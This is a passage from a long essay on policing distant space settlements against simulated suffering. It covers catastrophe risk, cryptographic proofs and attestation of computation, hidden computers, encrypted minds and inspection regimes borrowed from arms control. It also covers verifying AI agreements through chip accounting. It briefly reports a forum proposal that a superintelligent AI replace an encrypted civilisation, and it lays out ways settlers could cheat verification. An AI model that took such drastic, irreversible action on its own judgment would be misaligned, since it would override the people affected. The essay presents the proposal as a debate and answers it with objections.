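Haqq-Misra doubts that states will create a stronger authority. He points out that no state able to launch spacecraft has ratified the Moon Agreement of 1979, which would have put lunar resources under a new international regime, and that the United States has not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, which set up a similar body for the deep seabed. He calls this a working hypothesis, and a few treaties are weak evidence about politics in the distant future. His point about communication delays is harder to dismiss. Settlers who can't wait years for instructions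 will have to make some decisions themselves, and their own officials may be the ones breaking the rule.

### Many settlements and a very long time

Jordan Stone's estimate about colonies and suffering digital minds, given at the start, depended on the number of settlements. Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) develops the argument further. Time matters as much as the number of settlements. If each of *N* independent settlements has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that none does in *t* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*Nt*</sup>. With 100 million settlements, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance per year, a catastrophe is 99.995 per cent likely within 100,000 years.

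Stone is mainly worried about acts that could destroy a whole galaxy. One is triggering *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter. Stone thinks the most likely motive for such an act would be a wish to end suffering across a galaxy. Neighbours who knew about a hell and could not rescue anyone in it might therefore become dangerous themselves.

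Preventing these disasters would require a system of government that spreads at least as fast as the settlers. It would have to know every route to catastrophe, see everyone who might take one and be able to stop them. Stone says that these three requirements "basically describe God".

One commenter replied that people will almost certainly build superintelligent AI before they settle other stars, and that the AI would already control any territory they colonised. Stone answered that a ship might leave before the AI is built. But the objection supports Stone's main point, since it assumes that something powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe is already present wherever people settle.

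The calculation also assumes that the danger never declines. In the example, the combined risk from all settlements is one in 10,000 a year. If that risk halved every thousand years, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be only about 13 per cent. Settlements might become wiser or learn from one another's mistakes, though they might also drift further from the values they started with.

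Suffering differs from vacuum decay because one hell does not automatically create others. How seriously Stone's argument threatens a conduct condition therefore depends on how many violations the grantors can tolerate.

### When neighbours know and cannot stop it

Even a neighbour with perfect information might be unable to stop a violation if space favours *defence dominance*, where a settlement needs fewer resources to protect itself than others need to conquer it. Defenders can draw on a whole star's energy, while attackers have to carry or build everything they need. Defence dominance would let peaceful communities live without much fear of invasion, but it would also protect communities that inflicted extreme suffering.

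Stone holds the minority view that attackers will eventually win. Nobody can defend against vacuum decay, and self-replicating probes could study a settlement's defences and redesign themselves to overcome them. Stone concedes that individual star systems might hold out at first.

A fleet that could destroy a settlement might still be unable to rescue its victims. Wrecking every computer around the star would kill the minds running on them, so rescuers would have to capture the computers intact from owners who could delete or hide those minds. Defenders may therefore have the advantage against a rescue, even if attackers have it when they only want to destroy. If attackers had the advantage in general, the community could also threaten its neighbours, who might then leave it alone.

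### Acting before departure or on the spot

Grantors who want to prevent a violation, or end one quickly, therefore have to act before the settlers leave or have something at the destination that can act for them. This conclusion depends mainly on the assumptions that nothing travels faster than light and that settlements are light-years apart. The event horizon makes matters worse for the most distant settlements, but the conclusion holds without it. It also holds without defence dominance, because even an unbeatable fleet would arrive too late to help the first victims.

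Grantors can partly control whether the second assumption holds. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so inspectors based on Earth could supervise a community in the outer solar system much as governments supervise remote territories now. Grantors could give shares near home to the communities that worry them most, although a community that wanted a galaxy would be unlikely to consider this a fair exchange.

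Waiting would give the grantors more time to prepare. Ord calculates that each year of delay shrinks the region that people could ever affect by about one part in 5 billion, and that a million years would shrink it by about 0.02 per cent. The grantors could therefore spend a thousand years designing better checks and lose very little of it, provided that nobody else left in the meantime. If someone did leave early in a slow ship, the grantors might overtake it. At 10 per cent of light speed, the journey to Proxima Centauri takes 42 years, so a ship travelling at 90 per cent could leave 37 years later and still arrive first.

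Inspectors could search a ship and examine its AI systems before departure, but its crew's distant descendants may want things that nobody on board wanted. To prevent violations by those descendants, the grantors would need to send a permanent enforcer with the settlers. The grantors might still be able to check for violations from far away if the settlers' computers could send home proof of what they had run, though proof from Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to arrive.

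## Proving by cryptography what a computer has run

The settlers' computers could send home either a report signed by their own hardware or a mathematical proof of what they had computed. The grantors could check either without travelling. Engineers build both from older tools, hashes and digital signatures.

### Hashes and signatures

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of digits, called its hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A community can make a *commitment* to a program by publishing its hash before departure. When the community later reveals the program, anyone can hash it to confirm that it is the original.

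A *Merkle tree* does the same for something very large, such as a record of every step in a long calculation. A computer hashes each piece of the record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. If the record has a million pieces, the community can later reveal any one of them together with about 20 hashes, which are enough to show that the piece belonged to the original record.

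A *digital signature* shows who sent a message. The sender signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. In the RSA system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who works out the two primes can sign messages in the owner's name.

### Reports from secure hardware

*Attestation* is a signed statement by a piece of hardware about what software it is running. A typical system works like this:

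1. The manufacturer stores a private key inside each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the computer starts, permanent code on the chip hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece before running it, and so on.
3. The chip combines each new hash with its existing record and hashes the two together, so software that loads later can't erase an earlier entry.
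4. The inspector sends the chip a random number.
5. The chip signs the record and the random number together and sends them back.
6. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the record with the one that approved software would produce. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording.

Distant settlers would wait too long for an inspector's random number. The grantors could instead broadcast random numbers continuously, and the settlers' chips could sign each one as it came in.

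The record shows which software the computer loaded, but not everything that happened afterwards. An approved program with a security flaw could load correctly and then run whatever an intruder gave it. The inspector also has to trust that the chip's owner has not tampered with it.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

*Verifiable computation* lets a weak computer confirm that another computer ran a stated program correctly, without rerunning the program or trusting the other computer. A simple example is the method that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s for checking the multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers), which makes up most of a language model's computation.

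Suppose the settlers multiply a matrix *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). They report a result *C* with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The inspector picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and does three small multiplications:

- *B* times (3, 7) gives (57, 77)
- *A* times (57, 77) gives (211, 479)
- *C* times (3, 7) gives (211, 486)

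If *C* were correct, the last two results would match. When the inspector picks whole numbers from 0 to 100 at random, this error goes undetected only if the second number is 0, which happens once in 101 times. The chance of missing it in two tests is one in 10,201. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion steps, while each test takes about 300 million.

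The settlers must commit to *C* before they learn the random numbers, or they could choose a wrong answer that passes. *Interactive proofs* extend the idea to whole programs. The checker asks a series of random questions, and each answer reduces a claim about a large calculation to a claim about a smaller one.

Such an exchange would be far too slow between stars. With the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, the settlers' computer instead hashes its own commitment and uses the result as the random question, so a single message is enough. Cryptographers call a proof *succinct* if it is much shorter than the calculation and quick to check. They call it *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, as Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) recount.

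### What proofs cost

Most current research serves customers who buy answers from an AI company. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, explain that a provider might secretly run a smaller model than the one it advertises. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a new proof system and compares it with several others:

| System | Largest model | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor |
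| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | under 15 minutes per run |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics chip |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion parameters | about 111 tokens a second on one graphics chip |

Anthropic built FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, among the largest models for which anyone has published proofs. The job is easier because the model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for any one token (a word or part of a word). *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes converting a DeepSeek model into provable form. Each of its proofs can confirm earlier ones, so the proofs stay the same size however long the calculation is, which is useful for anyone who has to transmit them between stars.

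Researchers have also begun to prove how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests this on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving time for a 512-token challenge rose from 15.7 seconds on the smallest model to 130.6 seconds on the largest, which has about 104 times as many parameters.

A 4,096-token proof from Sable costs 6.4 cents at public prices, but takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. If settlers had to prove everything they ran, using the same machines, they would have about 2 per cent of their computing power left for the calculations themselves. A community that valued its share for the computing it could do there would lose almost all of that value.

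Proving only a sample would take much less computation. The settlers could commit to a record of all their work, then prove a random 1 per cent of it, with a computing overhead of about half. A single false segment would usually go undetected, but if a hidden simulation filled 1,000 segments, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 23,000. The random choice would have to come from a broadcast the grantors made after the settlers had committed. If the settlers derived it from a hash of their own commitment, they could quickly try 23,000 slightly different commitments and look for one whose sample missed the simulation.

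*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another method that saves computation by revealing only part of a committed record. In the paper's comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, while this method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole run. The checker then sees only the values along a path through the network, so it can miss an error elsewhere.

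Proofs also require exact arithmetic, but ordinary AI chips round numbers differently depending on how they group the work. Sable therefore produces proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's top choice for the next token matches the original's at 86 per cent of positions, and it scores 1.4 percentage points lower on a broad test of knowledge. Digital minds might reasonably refuse to have their thinking converted in this way. The conversion may not be necessary, since *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports proofs for models running in their normal arithmetic.

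### What a proof establishes

These proofs establish only that a program *P*, given an input *x*, produced an output *y*. Any details that the designers leave out of this statement remain unproved. FlashProve, for example, accepts a reply that the provider has cut short, because the model also produced the shorter text. A proof can also be trusted only if the software that checks it has no bugs. Anthropic verified the mathematics of FlashProve with the proof checker Lean, but only tested the programs that implement it.

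A correct proof would still leave the grantors without several things they need to know:

- whether the settlers ran anything else on the same machine before or afterwards
- what they ran on other machines
- where the input came from, or what it represents
- what happened outside computers, for example to animals on a seeded planet
- whether *P* contains a suffering mind

If someone supplied a test for suffering, the settlers could include it in the proof by running it on each state of *P* and proving that it never found a violation. The proof would be only as reliable as the test, and researchers still disagree about what such a test should look for.

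### Programs that no checker can classify

Grantors would prefer to examine a program before anyone runs it, but *Rice's theorem*, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a general method. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

The theorem concerns what a program computes, and suffering may also depend on how it does the computing, but a short argument gives the same result. Suppose a detector could always correctly determine whether a program would ever create a suffering mind. We could write a program that searches for whole-number solutions to a polynomial equation and creates a suffering mind if it finds one. The detector would flag this program exactly when the equation had a solution. Mathematicians completed a proof in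 1970 that no procedure can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution, so no perfect detector can exist.

Imperfect detectors can be built for programs that contain a hell. A detector may answer "don't know", and grantors may forbid every program it can't clear. Inspectors could also test a program with a fixed time limit by running it to the end, but if it contained a hell, the test would create the victims.

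The grantors could more simply limit a community to programs from an approved class, such as weather models that follow a published template and stay below a certain size. The settlers could prove that they had run a member of the class without revealing which one. But some harmless-looking programs can run other programs. Players have built working computers inside the video game Minecraft, and settlers with enough computing power could in principle build one that runs a mind inside an approved game. The grantors would have to exclude every program this flexible or control the inputs as well. Either restriction would seriously hamper historians and scientists, who often don't know in advance what they will need to simulate.

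People who want to regulate AI on Earth have a similar difficulty. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an agreement would ideally ban dangerous AI, but people don't understand the dangers well enough to check whether an AI is dangerous. The report proposes checking instead that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs, which are easier to define. Grantors could similarly cap the memory or speed of any program outside the approved class, though this would forbid many harmless programs and might still allow small minds that suffer.

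### Computers that nobody declared

A community that wanted to run a hell could send valid proofs from its declared computers while running the hell on an undeclared one. Only a physical search or an accounting of chips and energy could reveal that computer.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends several overlapping checks. Inspectors would visit suspected sites, examine suppliers' records and install cameras in data centres. They would compare buildings with their plans to find hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, and use infrared images to look for unexplained heat. They would also look for implausible declarations, such as a big AI company's claim to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. Engineers are developing tools for verification, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) covered zero-knowledge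 proofs, secure hardware, repeated calculations and analogue sensors.

The *AI 2040* scenario, which contains the Space Governance Plan, relies on such checks between the United States and China. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones through customer records, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. *AI 2040* estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of chips. It accepts the gap because, by its calculation, a country would need more than a decade to build a decisively powerful AI with the rest.

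The same gap would be more serious under a conduct condition, because a hell has no minimum size. In the earlier model, a community left free would spend a fifth of its share on forbidden activity. If it could hide 1.5 per cent of its resources and used them all for that purpose, leakage would be 7.5 per cent. This is below the 20 per cent limit for a harm of 10, but well above the 2.2 per cent limit for a harm of 100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes exempting small computers to save their owners trouble. This would widen the gap, because although a personal computer can't support a large training run, a future one might be able to hold a mind.

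Advanced chips are easy to trace today because only a few factories make them, but settlers would build their own. The grantors could try to count energy instead, comparing what the community collected with what its declared machines used. For a star like the Sun, an error of one part in a million would be 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> watts, about 20 million times the power humanity uses now. At the 20 watts a human brain needs, that could run 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> minds. To keep leakage very low, the grantors would need to watch the factories as well as the power supply, which requires a person or machine on site.

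### Proving a match without revealing a design

A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads may have to prove that an object is a real warhead without showing how it works. Earlier proposals would have measured the object and used electronics, known as an *information barrier*, to hide everything except whether it was real. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder to certify. Their alternative, published in *Nature* in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, avoids measuring the secret information.

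The inspector starts with a reference warhead known to be genuine, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile. In the procedure Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe, the host then secretly loads each of two sets of neutron detectors with the "negative" of the image that the reference warhead would produce. The inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. Both objects then go in front of a beam of neutrons. If they match, each new image fills in its negative and every detector shows roughly the same total, so the inspector sees no picture of either object.

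Physics World explains the idea with a game of marbles, in which Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. If each cup holds 30, she prepares two buckets of 70. Bob empties one cup into each bucket and counts 100 in both, whichever way he pairs them. If one cup holds 40, she needs buckets of 70 and 60, and Bob counts 100 in both only if he pairs them as she planned. Otherwise he counts 90 and 110. Each round catches a cheat half the time, so five rounds give more than 95 per cent confidence.

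Other researchers have removed the electronics completely. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) describes how to hide a warhead's shape and composition with a physical version of a hash.

A community could use this approach if it would show its design to one trusted examiner but not to its neighbours. The examiner would approve a reference copy, and the settlers would prove that what they were running matched it. But the method doesn't work if the reference is bad, and when it is used on warheads, the inspector has to be in the room. It also can't find a warhead that the host has left in a tunnel. Grantors mostly want proof that something is absent, and matching declared objects can't provide that.

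### Chips and keys that age

People with physical access to secure processors have repeatedly extracted their keys or falsified their reports. Distant settlers would own their machines and could work on them for thousands of years. One success would be enough if other chips shared the same key, or if the grantors accepted unlimited reports from the compromised chip. Attestation therefore suits a ship that inspectors can search before departure much better than a settlement they will never visit.

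Mathematical proofs depend on the assumption that certain problems are too hard for a cheat to solve, rather than on the chip, and such assumptions can fail. On 19 September 2026, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) announced the two prime factors of an 896-bit number from a public list of RSA challenges. Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to adapt existing software. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one graphics chip would do in 30 years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that this was the second record in 16 days, but that ordinary computers still could not break the 2,048-bit keys in common use. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found ways to attack 1,024-bit keys with fewer resources (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys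 Cheaper to Attack*).

A more serious warning came in December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not said which systems are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Many secure chips sign their reports using elliptic curves, which provide short keys and signatures.

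The replacements are safer but new. Some of the new US standards rest on *structured lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers called CIRG, describes a new quantum attack that exploits this regular structure. The attack would currently need vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical, but CIRG expects others to improve it. Anthropic found no better attack on the less efficient mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices.

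Sable and FlashProve rely mainly on hash functions for their security and use neither elliptic curves nor lattices. Cryptographers call this a weaker assumption because less has to be true for the scheme to be safe, since nearly all the alternatives need hash functions as well. The drawback is larger proofs. zkLLM, which relies on elliptic curves, produces a 183-kilobyte proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, while Sable's proof for a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 141 megabytes. For messages to a distant grantor, the larger proof is probably worth sending. Hash functions can also fail. Researchers found ways to produce two files with the same hash under the once standard MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017.

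Proofs also need a larger margin against a cheat with a star's energy. A cheat trying to fool Sable by luck would need on the order of 2<sup>103</sup>, or 10<sup>31</sup>, hash calculations, which nobody on Earth could perform. But a star could theoretically support 10<sup>47</sup> bit erasures a second, enough to finish in far less than a second even if each hash took a million erasures. Longer hashes and more random challenges would fix the problem. If fooling the system took 2<sup>256</sup> hash calculations, the same star would need far longer than the age of the universe. Quantum computers could search faster, so designers would want an even wider margin.

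Nobody can choose a safety margin against a future mathematical discovery, so CIRG advises engineers to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics and make each one easy to replace. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) likewise treats the ability to switch as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. But a replacement would reach the settlers no faster than any other message, and settlers who had discovered a weakness in the old scheme themselves could send false proofs until it arrived. If the grantors required separate proofs under several unrelated schemes, settlers would have to break all of them to cheat, but honest settlers would have to spend computation on every proof.

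## Inspecting simulations without exposing those who live in them

Settlers can prove which program they ran without revealing what was in it. But someone or something has to examine the simulated minds to find out whether any of them suffered, and the people who own or live in the simulation may have good reasons to object.

A company may want to keep a design secret, and a settlement is harder to attack if its neighbours can't study its defences. People pray, confess and have sex in private, and would presumably want to do so in a simulated world too. An inspector can't protect their privacy just by staying in public places, because the computer stores the streets, the bedrooms and everyone's thoughts in the same memory.

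Digital people have a further reason to fear inspectors. Anyone who can read a digital mind completely can copy it, and *Secure homes for digital people* warns that someone with a person's code could "run tons of copies in horrible conditions". An inspector who was careless with the code could therefore enable the kind of abuse he was investigating. The essay proposes cryptographically disguising each person's program together with a small virtual home, where they control what they see and hear and can pause themselves. An outside observer could not tell such a home from a torture cell disguised in the same way.

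### Computing on encrypted data

A computer normally has to decrypt a file before processing it. *Fully homomorphic encryption* removes that step. *Exploring Fully Homomorphic Encryption* gives the example of another company's spam filter, which checks your emails while they are still encrypted and returns an encrypted verdict that only you can read.

The RSA system can do part of this. In a toy version, numbers wrap round at 33, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock, and anyone can encrypt a number by cubing it. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 64, which wraps round to 31. A host who sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which wraps round to 17. The owner decrypts 17 with the private key and gets 8, the product of 2 and 4. The host has done the multiplication without knowing what the numbers were. (Here the host could find them by trying all 33 possibilities, but real systems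 use numbers hundreds of digits long.)

RSA can multiply encrypted numbers but not add them. In *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, Schneier reports that the IBM researcher Craig Gentry found a secure system that does both, and explains that addition and multiplication are enough for any computation.

In principle, a host could run a mind while it stays encrypted. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes a thought experiment in which someone encrypts a copy of their brain and gives it to a host. The host simulates a year of the brain's activity and returns the result, still encrypted. The owner decrypts it and has a brain that is a year older, while the host has learned nothing about that year.

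*Secure homes for digital people* guesses that this kind of encryption will eventually slow a computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A community that used it to hide a simulated hell could punish at most a hundredth as many victims with the same computing power. It would have no reason to accept that loss unless outsiders could get at its computers, since it could otherwise hide the hell just as well by keeping the computers locked away.

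### Whether an encrypted mind can suffer

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised a thought experiment about an encrypted simulation of a conscious mind. The paper *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* develops it into an argument that the mind would remain conscious even if nobody could ever decrypt it. A company might encrypt its simulated workers to get their work without anybody having to experience doing it. When it decrypted the results, it would find everything conscious workers would have produced, perhaps including essays about consciousness. It would be odd if encryption had removed the experience but left the work unchanged.

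In the argument's next step, someone moves the key away from the computer, a centimetre at a time, until it is a light year away. No single centimetre seems likely to end the mind's experience. Someone then destroys the key. If that ended the mind's experience, it would have done so from a light year away, without changing anything in the computer.

Anyone who thinks software can't feel will reject the argument's first step. Others find the idea of an encrypted mind so strange that they conclude no computer simulation can be conscious. Grantors who already forbid simulated hells because software might feel should apply the same caution to encrypted ones. Otherwise, a community could make any hell legal by encrypting it.

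### What outsiders owe to a world they cannot read

In an online debate about what a superintelligent AI should do if it found an encrypted civilisation but had no key, one participant proposed replacing the civilisation with unencrypted happy lives, which would need far less computing power. He also argued that a civilisation with nothing to hide could prove that. Outsiders would then think worse of those that stayed silent, so the best of these would come forward too, and so on until only the most abhorrent stayed silent.

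The person who posed the question replied that people who already exist have a claim that possible replacements lack, and that a civilisation's secrecy is weak evidence of what most of its inhabitants want. The argument from silence also depends on proof requiring little computation. If a proof takes 40 or 50 times as much computation as the original work, as it does in one current system, many harmless communities would stay silent too.

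Another participant thought outsiders should leave such a civilisation alone, since it might have encrypted itself to escape people who exterminate societies they consider unhappy. He imagined people who destroy black holes because they believe the universes inside contain more pain than pleasure. Beings outside our universe could destroy us by the same reasoning. He would support force against a civilisation known to be sadistic, but he said that acting on a guess would be genocide.

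Someone else suggested a rescue in which the AI would encrypt a copy of itself under the same key and insert it into the computation, where it could see everything and stop any torture. The forum commenter Livengood later doubted that this would always be possible, because some encryption schemes may let a host run a computation without being able to encrypt anything new. Even a copy that succeeded couldn't report what it had found, because its messages would come out encrypted.

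Grantors have an easier choice than the AI because they can act before the world exists. They could forbid any encrypted computation large enough to hold a mind unless five trustees each held part of the key and any three of them could together decrypt the computation. One trustee could represent the inhabitants. This would leave most privacy intact, although a community could still break the rule on a computer it hadn't declared.

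### Deciding who may learn what

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *structured transparency* for arrangements that control who can learn what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. A secret ballot, for example, reveals the total but not how anyone voted. But showing a doorman your driving licence to prove your age also shows him your name and address. Trask and colleagues call this the *bundling problem*, and a simulated world is an extreme case of it.

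The table compares four designs, from the least to the most intrusive:

| Design | What the inspector sees | What the grantors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report with spot checks | A random sample of declared worlds | The declaration, and whether the sample matches it |
| Yes-or-no inspector | Everything in the world it tests | "Compliant" or "not compliant" |
| Managed access | Whatever is needed to settle a stated suspicion | The finding and the evidence for it |
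| Full access | Everything | Anything the inspector chooses to report |

### Self-reports and one-word answers

The OPCW, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, starts with members' self-reports. Its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reminds members that they must declare relevant chemicals and facilities every year. The OPCW assesses the declarations, routinely inspects declared sites, and can make further inspections when a member requests them, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

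Syria shows how badly declarations can fail. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which outsiders thought it had eliminated by 2016. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, OPCW investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. In March, after more than 11 years of questions, OPCW (2026) still didn't consider the declaration accurate or complete. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at undeclared sites two months later. Syria's new government, which had promised full cooperation in 2025, helped them. A community running a simulated hell may likewise keep it hidden until different people take charge.

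Spot checks can catch false statements about declared worlds, but may take a long time to find a rare one. If a community declares a million worlds and ten are hells, an inspector who samples 1 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of them. Ten yearly samples would raise this to about 63 per cent if the community didn't move its victims between visits.

An inspector that answers only yes or no could examine every declared world and still reveal very little. Trask and colleagues compare this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. In a simulation, the inspector could be a program that reads every mind, sends out one word and then erases its memory.

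A yes-or-no answer could leak secrets if the grantors could change the question. Twenty such answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so a dishonest grantor could gradually reconstruct a weapon design. The grant should therefore fix the question and limit how often anyone may ask it.

An inspector that sees everything also raises what Trask and colleagues call the *recursive oversight problem*, because someone must oversee the inspector. The community will suspect it of leaking secrets, and the grantors will suspect the community of tampering with it. Both sides could study its code in advance, and attestation or a zero-knowledge proof could then show that the agreed program had run. Forethought supports auditing computers in every settlement but would probably object without strong guarantees that the auditor could enforce only a narrow set of rules.

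A bare verdict of "not compliant" is also a poor basis for punishment. A community that receives only this verdict doesn't know which mind was suffering or why, so it can't reply that the mind chose the pain or that a surgeon had no gentler treatment. The verdict could justify a closer inspection, but not taking a galaxy from the community.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a closer look through *challenge inspections*, in which one member state asks the OPCW to investigate a suspicion about another. The treaty annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces, describes the procedure:

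1. The accusing state names the site and explains its suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters majority and only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.
2. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. No inspector may come from either state.
3. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. It must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 36 hours.
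4. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. Access must begin within 108 hours of their arrival at the border.
5. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. It may also let the inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random.
6. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is innocent.

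Steps 4 to 6 are called *managed access*. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive method they think will work, and may not keep irrelevant material.

Several of these rules would fail if applied to simulations. Logging off the computers would hide what the inspectors had come to see. The minimum notice and the longest wait for access add up to 120 hours, which is nearly 14 years for a mind running a thousand times faster than a brain. The owner could delete the victims in far less time. The treaty also exempts people leaving the site from searches, so someone might carry out a mind on a future memory card.

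The grantors could address the problem of delay by requiring the computer to pause as soon as a request arrived and publish a hash of its memory. The inhabitants would notice nothing, and the owner couldn't alter the memory later without changing the hash. A yes-or-no inspector could then run the equivalent of the limited chemical test, reporting only whether one region of the memory contained a forbidden state.

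A right to inspect achieves little if nobody exercises it. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The United States believes that Russia has an undeclared programme, and Ukraine alleges that Russian forces have used chemical agents thousands of times. Yet FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, noted in February that members had not begun a formal OPCW investigation of Russia.

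States have asked for less confrontational missions instead of challenge inspections. An accuser probably fears retaliation, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. Some officials and analysts have warned that the right to demand a challenge inspection will stop deterring anyone if it is never used. Supporters could answer that it has deterred violations nobody heard about, though it evidently didn't deter Syria. Grantors could avoid relying on an accuser by choosing some sites for challenge inspections at random.

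### Full access

The convention gives inspectors wider powers when they investigate the alleged use of a weapon. acts.co.za's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* grants them access to "any and all areas" that the attack could have affected, and to hospitals and refugee camps. No state had requested such an investigation by July 2025 either.

Full access to a simulation would let inspectors read every mind in it from beginning to end. This would expose the victims as well as the owners, and people who have been tortured may not want strangers to replay their torture. Grantors could reserve full access for cases where a narrower inspection had already found strong evidence of abuse, and require inspectors to work on the community's own machines so that no copy of anyone left the site. They could also ask victims for permission first, except where someone had designed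 the victims to refuse.

### When the test creates the victim

Running a new program to see what it does would create any victims it contained, and encrypting the test wouldn't protect them if encrypted minds can feel.

Suppose a civilisation has 10<sup>12</sup> programs, and one in a million would put a single mind in agony. Running every program for an hour of its inhabitants' time would cause a million hours of agony, or about 114 years. Running each for only a second would reduce this to less than 12 days, but a second may be too short to tell despair from surprise.

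If owners must keep records, inspectors can check programs that have already run without rerunning them. Rerunning a program would put anyone who suffered in it through the same pain again, but reading a record of that pain doesn't. An inspector who wanted to ask a stored mind how it felt would still have to run it.

A new program has no record, so its builders could introduce experiences gradually, as doctors raise the dose of an experimental drug, and stop at the first sign of serious distress. The inspector would then be responsible for a distressed mind in storage, and should have the same duty to relieve its suffering as anyone else who discovered one.

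### A billion false alarms

Suppose that inspectors have a painless test that catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent programs. If a million of the 10<sup>12</sup> programs are violations, the test catches 990,000 of them but also flags about a billion innocent programs. If every alarm led to full access, inspectors would read the minds in about a thousand innocent programs for each violation they found.

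More tests would help if their mistakes were independent. A second test with the same accuracy would leave about 980,000 real violations and a million false alarms still flagged. A third would leave about 970,000 real violations and a thousand false alarms, but by then the inspectors would have missed nearly 30,000 violations, about three times as many as with one test.

But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. An unusual mind whose intense joy looks like agony on one test may look the same on all three, especially if the tests rely on the same theory of feeling. If 1 per cent of the original false alarms came from minds like this, about 10 million innocent programs would fail every test, and only about 9 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. Inspectors should use tests based on different theories and give the accused a chance to explain.

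Inspectors could also concentrate on groups where violations are more common. In a group where one program in a thousand is a violation, about half of the alarms from a single test would be correct. Choosing groups by their beliefs would punish people for their doctrines, so inspectors should look for suspicious conduct, such as unexplained power use or encryption without a trustee's key. A complaint from someone inside a simulation would be even better evidence.

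### Calling an inspector from inside

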